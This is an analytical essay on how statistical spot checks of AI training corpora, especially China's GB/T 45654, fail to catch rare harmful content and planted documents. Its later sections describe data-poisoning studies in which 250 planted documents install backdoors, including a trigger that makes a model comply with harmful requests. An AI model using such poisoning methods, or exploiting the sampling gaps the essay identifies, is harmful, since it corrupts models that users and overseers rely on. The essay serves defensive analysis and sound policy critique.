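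The binomial formula assumes that the lot is much larger than the sample, so that removing the sampled items leaves the rest almost unchanged. For a small lot, statisticians use the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for the items already drawn. SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans*, documentation for a statistics package, distinguishes this case, where the plan's behaviour depends on the number of bad items in the lot as well as on the sample. Correcting for lot size multiplies the standard error by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), where *N* is the size of the lot and *n* is the size of the sample. With a sample of 4,000 items, the standard error shrinks by 23% for a corpus of 10,000, by 0.2% for a corpus of a million, and by a negligible amount for a corpus of a billion. The binomial figures are therefore slightly pessimistic for small corpora and accurate for large ones.

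The technical spot check instead sets its sample at 10% of the data. For a corpus of a billion documents, the sample is 100 million and the standard error is about 0.001 percentage points, so almost all the error in the result comes from the tools. For a collection of 10,000 items, the sample is only 1,000 and the standard error is 0.44 points. A fixed number of items gives the same precision whatever the size of the corpus, so the manual check is better designed in this respect.

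The guarantee covers the average across everything the assessor sampled as one lot. If a group of websites supplies 1% of the corpus, about 40 of the 4,000 sampled items come from it, too few to conclude much about that group. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current international standard for this kind of inspection, is meant for a series of lots from one producer using one production process. If there are several producers or processes, inspectors are to apply it to each separately. In a web crawl, every author is a separate producer, so a rule meant to provide assurance about a particular part of the corpus must require sampling that part.

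### Small samples from single sources

The 5% limit applies to each source separately, but it gives much weaker protection because the State Administration for Market Regulation set no minimum sample size. A provider that checks 100 pages of a website may accept the site if no more than five are bad. If 8% of the site's pages are bad, the sample will still pass 18% of the time. The table shows how this probability depends on the sample size.

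| Pages sampled | Bad pages allowed | Chance that a source at 8% passes | Chance that a source at 3% fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 | 52% | 12% |
| 100 | 5 | 18% | 8% |
| 400 | 20 | 1.3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

A provider that wants to use a site therefore has a reason to take a small sample. With a sample of 20 pages, a site well over the limit is more likely to pass than to fail. Small samples would also lead the provider to reject more clean sites by accident, but it can guard against this by taking larger samples from the sites it cares about.

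The second test, run after collection, catches more of the sources that exceed the limit. If both tests use independent samples of 100 pages, a source with 8% prohibited pages has about a 3% chance of passing both. But the reference method does not tell the outside assessor to check whether the samples were large enough, so a record showing 1 prohibited page in 20 meets the limit just as one showing 50 in 1,000 does.

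Dodge and Romig's approach would start from the protection wanted and work back to the number of defective pieces a sample may contain. Their 1929 paper uses the same 5% figure in an example. Lots contain 1,000 pieces, 1% of pieces are normally defective, and the consumer accepts a 10% risk that a lot that is 5% defective will pass. The plan that requires the least inspection overall is to sample 130 pieces and allow three defective ones, or 2.3% of the sample. This is less than half the 5% limit because a bad lot can produce a sample with few defects by chance.

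To keep the chance of passing a source with more than 5% bad pages at or below 10%, a 100-page sample could contain at most one bad page. The Chinese rule applies the 5% limit to the sample itself, so it allows five, and a source in which 6% of pages are bad passes 44% of the time.

### Items that come in clusters

The binomial formula requires a sample drawn item by item from the entire corpus. This is simple when a provider has an index of all its documents. But large corpora are usually stored as many separate files, and it is easier to open a few files, or pick a few websites, and read a batch of items from each. Items from the same website tend to be similar. If one page of a site is pornographic, the next probably is too, so reading it adds less information than reading a page from somewhere else would.

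Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of items taken from each website. The correlation *ρ* measures how alike items from the same site are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any two items in the corpus, and 1 if all items from a site are alike. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independently drawn items that would give the same precision.

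Suppose the assessor picks 100 websites at random and takes 40 items from each, and the correlation between items from the same site is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so the 4,000 items give about as much information as 816 independent ones. The standard error at a rate of 4% rises from 0.31 to 0.69 percentage points. A corpus at 5% now passes about 10% of the time instead of 0.2%, and one at 4.5% passes about 25% of the time instead of 7%. Clustering also hurts providers, because a corpus at 3.5% now fails more than one time in five.

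The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the true value could be much higher for some kinds of content. It would be 1 in the earlier example of a web crawl whose bad pages all came from purely pornographic sites. Sampling forty pages from each of 100 sites would then give no more information about the crawl than sampling one page from each.

An assessor can avoid the loss altogether by drawing items individually from the full index, even though the web is naturally clustered. For lots whose quality varies from part to part, it is better still to take a random subsample from each part in proportion to its size, as Dodge and Romig's 1941 paper recommends, so that no part is over-represented by chance. GB/T 45654 requires only that items be selected randomly, and a random choice of 100 websites could arguably satisfy that.

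### Sampling again after a failure

A corpus at 4.5% has a 7% chance of passing one manual spot check. If the provider may draw a fresh sample after each failure, and needs only one pass, its chances improve with every attempt. The probability of passing at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *P*)ᵏ

where *P* is the chance of passing a single check. With *P* at 6.7% and ten attempts, this comes to about 50%. The provider has cleaned nothing in the meantime and its corpus is as bad as before.

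Repeated sampling is unlikely to get a very bad corpus through if the samples are properly random. At a true rate of 5%, ten attempts raise the chance of a pass to just under 2%. A pass is much more likely when the samples are clustered. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing because the items come from only 100 websites, at least one of ten attempts will pass about 65% of the time.

The reference method in GB/T 45654 contains no rule about drawing a new sample after one fails. It also specifies "no fewer than" 4,000 items, which permits a less obvious form of redrawing. A provider that finds 164 bad items in its first 4,000 could keep adding items until the running rate falls to 4%, and then stop. To prevent this, a rule has to fix the sample size before anyone looks at the data.

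Industrial inspection does allow second samples, but under conditions that stop a producer from resampling until it passes. In Dodge and Romig's double sampling, the inspector takes a second sample only if the first is inconclusive, and then judges both together. If the provider with a corpus at 4.5% had to combine its ten samples into one of 40,000 items, with an acceptance number of 1,600, it would pass less than one time in a million. The extra samples therefore help this provider only if it can report the best one alone.

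In Dodge and Romig's scheme, inspectors examine every piece in a lot that finally fails, and correct or replace the defective ones they find. People can't read a billion documents, but the equivalent for a training corpus would be to filter everything again with better tools before drawing a new sample, which is legitimate when the corpus has changed.

Under the industrial standards, inspectors also keep track of failures. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), the previous edition of the international standard, distinguishes a lot's first inspection from its inspection when resubmitted after a failure. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), an older American standard that has since been cancelled, required stricter sampling plans when two out of five or fewer consecutive lots failed. Resubmitted lots did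 not count in this tally, so a supplier could not offset its failures by resubmitting lots until they passed. After five failures under the stricter plans, acceptance stopped until the contractor had taken corrective action. The spot checks in GB/T 45654 do not become stricter after failures, so a provider faces the same test on its tenth attempt as on its first.

### Who draws the sample, and from what

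All of these probabilities assume that chance alone decides which items the reviewers see, and a little interference can change the result. A corpus with 5% prohibited data yields about 200 prohibited items in a sample of 4,000. If the person preparing the sample replaces 40 of them (1% of the sample) with harmless items, the corpus passes. The swaps could look like routine cleanup, such as leaving out pages that failed to load or seemed unrepresentative.

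GB/T 45654 does not specify who draws the 4,000 items. It applies to service providers and also serves as a reference for authorities and third-party evaluators, so the person drawing the sample may work for the company that needs the pass. For manufactured goods, ISO's 1999 edition likewise allows the supplier's own quality department, the buyer or an independent body to be responsible for inspection. But self-inspection is riskier for a training corpus. A buyer who receives the goods can discover that the supplier's inspection was wrong, whereas chatbot users never receive the corpus, and an outside assessor may see only what the provider chooses to show. Someone who loses nothing if the corpus fails should therefore draw the random sample.

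An honestly drawn sample is just as uninformative if it comes from data other than the final training corpus. Suppose a provider shows an assessor 90% of its corpus, with a contamination rate of 3%, and later adds the remaining 10%, with a rate of 20%. A sample from the first part passes more than 99.9% of the time, although the corpus used in training has a rate of 4.7%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because developers continue to add and remove data, and change how often they repeat each source, until training begins and sometimes after that.

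The Department of Defense required contractors to assemble products into identifiable lots and to keep each lot intact in storage. For a training corpus, the provider would have to fix a complete list of files, with a digital fingerprint of each, before the assessor draws the sample. The assessor would choose the items with random numbers that the provider could not predict, and someone would later have to compare the list with the records of the training run. Without these steps, a passed sample proves something only about a set of files, and the assessor has to take the provider's word that the model was trained on them.

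### What a pass permits in absolute terms

In a corpus of a billion documents, a contamination rate of 4% means 40 million prohibited documents. A reviewer who spent one minute on each, eight hours a day, every day, would need about 228 years. An inspector may consider a sampling interval from 3.4% to 4.6% narrow, but its two ends are 12 million documents apart.

A corpus can pass and still contain 40 million prohibited documents, but passing does not give the provider a right to keep them. Chinese providers have a separate duty to filter. Similarly, under the Department of Defense standard, using a quality limit gives the contractor no right to supply any defective unit.

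The count also doesn't measure how serious the 40 million are. Manufacturers commonly divide defects by severity, and ISO's 1999 edition sets very small limits for the most serious class and larger ones for the others. The Department of Defense had a special category for critical defects, meaning those likely to make a product unsafe for its users. The Chinese spot check applies one acceptance number to all the listed risks, so a sample with 160 bomb-making manuals passes just as one with 160 insulting comments does. A percentage of this size is the wrong measure for content so dangerous that a few documents matter.

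The permitted number of prohibited documents also grows with the corpus, while the reviewers still read 4,000 items. At a rate of 4%, a corpus of ten million documents contains 400,000 prohibited ones, and a corpus of ten billion contains 400 million.

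## Rare content that a percentage check misses

A sample of 4,000 items is large enough to estimate a contamination rate near 4%, but far too small to detect a few hundred especially dangerous files in a huge corpus. Showing that the corpus contains no such files requires checking all of it.

A check needs to find only one example to detect prohibited content. If *π* is the contamination rate, a sample of *n* items includes at least one prohibited item with probability 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ. At a rate of 4%, a sample of 100 items includes a prohibited item 98% of the time. At a rate of one in a million, a sample of 4,000 includes one only 0.4% of the time.

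### The rule of three

Suppose an assessor draws *n* items and finds nothing wrong with any of them. The true rate could still be above zero, because a slightly contaminated corpus often produces a clean sample. To find how high the rate could plausibly be, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

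*n* × ln(1 − π) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *π* is small, ln(1 − π) is almost exactly −π, so

*π* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a random sample of n documents contains no prohibited content, the 95% upper bound on the prohibited share of the corpus is about 3/n. A clean sample of 1,000 documents gives a bound of 0.3%, or three million documents in a corpus of a billion. A clean sample of 4,000 lowers the bound to 0.075%, or 750,000 documents. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

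A sampling plan with an acceptance number of zero fails the lot if the sample contains even one bad item. The Standardization Administration of China's check of 1,000 preprocessed items, in GB/T 45652, is nearly such a plan. The table shows how often a sample contains no bad items.

| True contamination rate | Bad documents per billion | Chance that 1,000 items are all clean | Chance that 4,000 items are all clean |
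| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10 million | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.3% | 3 million | 5% | 0.0006% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 37% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 90% | 67% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 99% | 96% |

Zero acceptance is harsh for ordinary prohibited content. A corpus with 0.1% prohibited content has one-fortieth of the share that the manual spot check allows, yet a 1,000-item sample from it contains a prohibited item 63% of the time, so the rule usually rejects it. But the rule gives almost no protection against content that is dangerous in small quantities, because a sample of the same size from a corpus with 10,000 prohibited documents per billion is nearly always clean.

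Solving the same equation for *n* shows that a 95% chance of finding at least one bad item requires a sample of about 3/*π* documents. That is 30,000 documents if the content makes up one document in 10,000, and 30 million if it makes up one in ten million.

### Showing that a corpus contains none

Suppose a corpus of *N* documents contains exactly one prohibited document. A random sample of *n* documents includes it with probability *n*/*N*, so a 10% sample misses it nine times out of ten, and a 99% sample misses it one time in a hundred. Only checking every document is certain to include it, and even then the detector may fail to flag it.

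Let *f* be the fraction of the corpus that a detector checks, *s* its sensitivity and *k* the number of bad documents. If the detector's errors are independent of one another, the chance that it misses all of them is approximately

(1 − *f* × *s*)ᵏ

Scanning a whole corpus with a mediocre detector can be far more informative than checking a small sample perfectly. A detector that catches only 50% of bad documents would miss all of five about 3% of the time, so a full scan that finds nothing puts the 95% upper bound at four bad documents. If an error-free check of 4,000 documents from a corpus of a billion finds nothing, the upper bound is about 750,000.

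The assumption of independent errors is optimistic, though, because a detector tends to miss similar bad documents together. For example, a keyword list that lacks the current slang for a drug misses every page that uses only the slang. A clean scan of the whole corpus is therefore good evidence of absence only for the kinds of content that the detector reliably recognises.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

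LAION-5B is an open dataset that developers used in part to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. It has more than 5.85 billion entries, according to its publisher, the non-profit LAION (2023). Each entry is a web link to an image, with a caption and some automatically generated scores, including one for how likely the image is to be sexually explicit. Developers who train on the dataset download the images themselves.

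In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched the LAION-5B dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*.

The validated images make up 0.000017% of the entries, or about one in 5.8 million. At that rate, an assessor would have to draw about 1,450 random samples of 4,000 entries to expect to find one. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the assessor would need to sample 17 million images.

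Thiel found the abuse images by looking where they were most likely to be. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the work began with an outside tip and that the first links he checked produced no matches. He then selected images by their keywords and by the dataset's own scores for explicit content. He submitted the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images, and passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may lawfully view them. He used the confirmed images to find similar ones elsewhere in the dataset, which gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check.

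A targeted search like this is good at finding prohibited images but can't estimate their rate, because it leaves most of the dataset unexamined. The count is a minimum both for that reason and because about 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, although the images behind them may have been online when developers trained their models. He thought the true number was at least 30% higher, and guessed that it could be two to five times what he had found. Even at five times the validated count, a sample of 4,000 would contain only 0.003 such images on average.

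LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) says it compared the entries with 16.2 million digital fingerprints of known material from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and with a smaller list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 links.

If LAION had deleted only those links, anyone could have compared the old and new versions of the dataset to get a list of abuse images. LAION hid the illegal links by removing tens of millions of others at the same time. From the less heavily filtered of its two new versions, it removed 65 million entries that had both a very high score for explicit content and suspicious keywords.

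LAION calls 2,236 links a "strict upper bound" and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands. But the bound covers only material that LAION's partners knew about by July 2024, and it relies on exact fingerprints, which don't match altered images. Thiel's higher guess covered all such images in the dataset, listed or not, so the two figures don't conflict.

### Why every file is matched against a list

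Sampling would be unsuitable for child abuse images even if they were common. Possessing them is a crime in most countries, and most American institutions may not view them even to verify what they are, as the AI Incident Database's *Report 3555* (2023) explains. A provider therefore can't ask ordinary staff to judge a random sample of suspect images. A regulator also couldn't reasonably tolerate any share of abuse images, since each copy prolongs the harm to the child.

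Companies instead check every file against a list of hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of known abuse images. A program computes each image's hash and looks for it on the list, so nobody has to open the image. A cryptographic hash matches only identical files, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. A perceptual hash, such as PhotoDNA's, changes little when someone resizes or compresses the image, so a program can also look for close matches.

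People judge the material in advance, when they build the hash list. In the United States, companies report suspected abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

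Matching misses any image that nobody has yet reported and reviewed, so finding those images takes a classifier. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new one and, unusually, published details of its evaluation. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), organisations that want to use it must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Review is essential for a dataset the size of LAION-5B, on which a classifier with a specificity of 99.9% would raise nearly six million false alarms.

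### What later scans found

Even list matching can produce many false alarms. In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of images and videos from the public web before training its models, removed the 1,098,047 that its tool flagged, and reported them to NCMEC. After people reviewed the flagged files, Amazon confirmed 4,376 as abuse material and retracted the other 99.6% of the reports. It explained that it had deliberately set a loose threshold for matches (The Star, *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*, 2026).

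The tool was more accurate than it seems from the 99.6% figure. If "billions" means at least two billion, it wrongly flagged no more than about 0.055% of what it scanned. Real finds were rarer, at most about two per million files. The errors did little harm to training, since Amazon lost only a tiny part of its data. They mattered much more once they were reported to child protection officials, who also complained that the reports lacked the details needed to investigate.

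Other developers search their training data too. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg (reprinted in The Star) that they had found and reported potential abuse material. Anthropic said it scans for such material but had not reported any from its training data. Companies other than Amazon sent NCMEC more than 12,000 reports in 2025 of material they had found in training data, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

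NudeNet, a smaller dataset, had a much higher rate. Researchers use its more than 700,000 images to build tools that detect nudity. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) announced that it had found nearly 680 images in the dataset that it knew or suspected to be abuse material, or that were otherwise harmful images of minors. C3P did not search for previously unknown abuse images. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019, and C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* lists more than 250 academic works that cited or used it or a classifier trained on it.

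At a rate of about 0.1%, a random sample of 4,000 images from NudeNet would contain four of these on average and at least one 98% of the time, so sampling could have detected the problem. But four is far below the manual spot check's acceptance number of 160, so the dataset would pass if these were the only bad items in the sample.

### Planted documents and the 2% allowance

The technical spot check has the same weakness on a larger scale. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 planted documents were enough to install a backdoor in models of every size tested. If an attacker planted that many in a corpus of a billion documents, the manual check's sample of 4,000 would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing any of them.

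The technical check covers 10% of the corpus, or 100 million documents. This sample will include about 25 of the planted documents, and the chance that it includes none is less than one in 100 billion. The sample is easily large enough for detection, but the corpus still passes. Under a 98% mark, it can pass with up to two million flagged documents in the sample, so 25 more flags make practically no difference.

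Checking the whole corpus wouldn't help either. The tools would examine all 250 planted documents, but the number of flags allowed would rise to 20 million. Similarly, a 10% check of LAION-5B would have covered about 100 of the 1,008 validated images and allowed almost 12 million flags.

The tools may also fail to recognise the planted documents. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The documents contained nothing on the Chinese list of risks, such as incitement or pornography, so a tool built for those risks would probably not flag them. A filter for garbled text might catch them, but the researchers also built a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, and an attacker could plant fluent text to create a backdoor of that kind.

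Lowering the acceptance number to zero would fix the rule, but the existing detector still wouldn't be designed to find planted text. The stricter rule would also reject almost every large corpus with the existing tools, because a specificity of 99.9% means about 100,000 false alarms in 100 million documents. A workable version would need a detector built for planted text, people to review what it flags, and a rule requiring a search of the entire corpus after a single confirmed find. The full search is necessary because removing only the 25 planted documents in the sample would leave about 225 in the rest of the corpus. Once a reviewer has identified the trigger, a simple text search can find every other document that contains it.

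## Whether the number or the share of examples matters

A percentage limit treats two corpora as equally risky if prohibited content makes up the same share of each, whatever their size. This is reasonable if good data dilute bad data, so that a thousand bad documents do less harm among a billion others than among a million. But if a model can learn a bad behaviour from a fixed number of examples, the limit gets weaker as corpora grow, because a 5% limit allows more bad documents in a larger corpus.

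Researchers have to vary the size of the corpus to tell whether the number or the share of bad documents matters. If they add bad documents but keep the corpus the same size, the number and the share rise together, so the result fits either view.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

The largest experiment of this kind is the one in which Souly and colleagues installed a backdoor with 250 planted documents. They pretrained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable values). Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power, so larger models also saw more clean data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and amount of text. They ran each combination three times with each of 100, 250 and 500 planted documents.

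The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens in every corpus. The table shows what share of each corpus this was and how many times larger a 5% allowance would be.

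| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 planted documents | 5% allowance as a multiple of that share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 1,400 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 4,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 17,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 31,000 |

The share falls by a factor of more than 20 from the top row to the bottom, but the backdoor worked about equally well in all four. It also appeared at a similar stage of training, after the models had seen a similar number of planted documents.

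For the largest model, 5% of the corpus is 13 billion tokens, or 7.7 million documents as long as the planted ones. The Chinese limit applies to items rather than tokens, but no plausible document length would close a gap this large.

### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

In a second experiment, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved copy. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the planted share of the new data from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate again followed the number of planted examples the model had seen. They also started from copies saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean data, where a batch is the group of examples a model processes before each update to its parameters. Four batches of planted examples were enough in each case, so four times as much clean training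 beforehand gave no protection.

How the planted examples were spread across batches made some difference. When the researchers packed many into the same batch, the model needed more of them to learn the behaviour. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn it.

Fine-tuning gave similar results with a more dangerous behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests but comply when the trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and it had little effect. An equation they fitted to the results shows how weak the influence of dataset size is. With *n* examples in total, of which *k* are planted,

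success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86ᵏ)

As *k* grows, 0.86ᵏ shrinks towards zero, and the size of the dataset stops mattering. Under this equation, an 80% success rate takes about 30 planted examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other equations could fit the same results.

The researchers also trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% once 50 to 90 examples were planted. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset, so a 5% limit would reject nearly all such attacks there. It is less than 0.1% of the largest dataset, far below the limit. China's zero tolerance for known risky content in fine-tuning data would help only if a reviewer recognised the planted examples.

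The number of examples needed depends on how the developer trains the model. In the tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 examples, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the model. So neither 250 documents in pretraining nor 50 to 90 examples in fine-tuning is a universal threshold.

### How lasting the effect is

Backdoors weakened when training continued on clean data alone. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the language switch faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps. The speed depended on how the researchers had distributed the planted examples. When Llama received all its planted examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples then cut the backdoor's success rate to almost zero.

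Training aimed directly at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Around 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training removed the switch almost completely from the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A developer can do this without knowing the trigger, but must know which behaviour to correct.

The experiments show that the share of planted documents was a poor predictor of success over a wide range of corpus sizes. They don't show that 250 documents would corrupt any model in any way an attacker likes. The triggers were rare strings that users would hardly ever type by accident. The behaviours in the pretraining tests, gibberish and German, are harmless in themselves, and more complicated ones may take more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the full safety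 training of a commercial model, and earlier studies disagree on this.

### Medical misinformation at 0.001%

Most prohibited content on the web has no trigger. False medical claims are more typical, and Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested them in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, using an open training corpus called The Pile. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to pass on medical errors. The models still did as well as uncorrupted ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

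Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of a news report on the study, gives more detail. When misinformation about vaccines made up 0.01% of the data, more than 10% of the models' answers contained wrong information. At 0.001%, more than 7% of the answers were harmful. Adjusting the prompts, further training on instructions and giving the model reference texts to consult did not solve the problem. In a larger version of the attack, the models also produced more harmful text about medical concepts that the false articles had not targeted.

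*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* is usually quoted for its percentages, but its results can also be expressed as numbers of documents. According to its supplement, the models with 1.3 billion parameters were trained on 31.4 billion tokens, and those with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion. A share of 0.001% is about 314,000 tokens for the smaller models and 1.05 million for the larger. The false articles in the main experiments averaged 600 tokens, so that share is about 520 articles for the smaller models and 1,750 for the larger. The lower figure is close to the numbers of documents that Souly and colleagues planted.

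Forecasts for bigger models depend heavily on whether the number or the share of examples matters. According to Kowatek's repost, the team estimated that a similar attack on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. This estimate assumes that the share has to stay the same. If the number matters instead, several hundred articles might be enough. The reported percentages can't be used to tell which matters, because 0.01% and 0.001% of the same corpus differ in both number and share.

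### The Ministry of State Security's 11.2%

On 5 August 2025, China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence agency, warned about contaminated training data. According to Zou's *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (2025), the ministry cited research showing that harmful output can increase by 11.2% when false text makes up 0.01% of the data. Zou does not name the research. Science and Technology Daily (2025) repeated the figure and also reported a 7.2% increase when false text makes up 0.001% of the data.

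The two figures almost certainly come from the vaccine experiment by Alber and colleagues. The shares of false text in the experiment match those in the news report, and the experiment's 11.2% and 7.2% fit the report's "over 10 percent" and "over 7 percent".

It is less clear what the percentages measure. Suppose an uncorrupted model gives harmful answers 20% of the time. A relative increase of 11.2% would raise this to 22.2%, which few users would notice, while an increase of 11.2 percentage points would raise it to 31.2%. The news report instead describes the figures as the share of all answers that were wrong or harmful. This suggests that 11.2% is an absolute quantity, either a rise in percentage points or the harmful share itself, although the warning seems to describe a relative rise. The rate for an uncorrupted model would show which reading is correct, but none of these accounts gives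 it.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, gives a smaller increase in harmful completions with 0.001% misinformation, 4.8% rather than 7.2%. The figures may differ because the team trained models of two sizes. The safest conclusion is that the effect at 0.001% was several percentage points.

On any of these readings, harm did not rise in proportion to the amount of false text. Ten times as much misinformation raised the figure from 7.2% to 11.2%, an increase of just over half. Removing 90% of the misinformation would therefore have removed about a third of the effect.

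The 5% limit is 500 times the level the ministry described as dangerous. Because there is a separate duty to filter, the limit does not formally contradict the ministry's warning, but a source that passes the 5% test may contain far more false text than the ministry warned about.

### Experiments in which the share matters

Dilution does seem to work against some other effects. Graf and colleagues tested preferences with no trigger, such as favouring Boeing over Airbus or the reverse. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. Text favouring one company made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of those tokens. They checked whether a model assigned higher probability to new statements favouring the promoted company than to the same statements with the names swapped.

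At a fixed share, the preference was roughly as strong in large models as in small ones, particularly at the higher shares. The largest corpus was 20 times the size of the smallest, so the largest model had seen 20 times as much promotional text. If only the number of examples mattered, one would expect that model to show a much stronger preference, unless the effect had already reached its maximum in the small ones. After fine-tuning on clean data, the small models kept about 40% of the effect, but models with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

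Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, drew a similar conclusion from fine-tuning. They used data that give a model a favourable attitude to a person, a religion or a country. Mixing 2,000 such examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, so doubling the number had no added effect while the share stayed at 40%. A stronger test would keep the number of such examples fixed and add increasing amounts of clean data, as Souly and colleagues did with their backdoors.

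The most detailed evidence comes from Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of harmless examples and examples of compliance with harmful requests. They then scored the change in each model's weights from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembled the effect of training only on harmful examples, as opposed to harmless ones or refusals.

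One experiment separated number from share by using datasets of 50, 100 and 200 examples, with harmful shares from 0% to 100%. Quadrupling the dataset at a fixed share changed the score by less than 0.02 on average. When the number of harmful examples was fixed, a higher share gave a higher score in every comparison. The share alone explained 92% to 97% of the variation in the score, compared with 61% to 76% for the number alone.

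The score measures a trace in the model's values, not its behavior, although models with higher scores also complied with harmful requests more often in separate tests. The score also depends on the answers in the training data. It stayed much lower when the researchers kept the same harmful requests but trained the model to refuse them. A checker that flagged every example on a forbidden subject would rate both datasets as equally bad.

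### Repeated examples and memorisation

That fine-tuning result contradicts the backdoor findings less than it seems to, because Bao and colleagues trained every model for 100 steps of 16 examples, or 1,600 examples including repeats. With a harmful share of 20%, the model trains on harmful examples 320 times whether the dataset has 50 examples or 200. The smaller dataset contains 10 harmful examples, each used 32 times, and the larger contains 40, each used 8 times.

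The number of different harmful examples therefore varied, but the total number of times they appeared in training depended only on their share. In this experiment, repeated examples could largely substitute for new ones. The experiment can't show whether extra clean training would have weakened the effect, because the total amount of training never changed.

Repetition matters in a different way when the harm lies in one particular text, such as a leaked address or a copyrighted passage. A model that memorises the text can reproduce it for a user. To study this, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (*Hubble*, 2025) inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into a large web corpus. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer of these options for small collections. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion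 and 500 billion tokens.

The insertions totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus. A model memorises a password better when it appears once in a small corpus than when it appears once in a large one, so the researchers recommend diluting sensitive data with more training text.

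This differs from the backdoor results, and the range of corpus sizes doesn't explain why. Wei and colleagues compared corpora that differed by a factor of five, and Souly and colleagues found no dilution over a factor of four, even when the model stayed the same size. One possible reason is forgetting, since in a larger corpus the model processes more unrelated text between copies of a passage. Wei and colleagues found in six further models that sensitive text could fade if it appeared only early in training. They therefore also recommend placing such text early.

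A percentage limit is badly suited to repeated items, even though dilution helps with them. The inserted texts averaged about 98 tokens, so 256 copies of one text take up only 0.000025% of a 100-billion-token corpus. A 5% allowance is about 200,000 times as large. Also, 256 copies of one home address count the same toward the limit as 256 different addresses that each appear once, although the model is more likely to memorise the repeated one.

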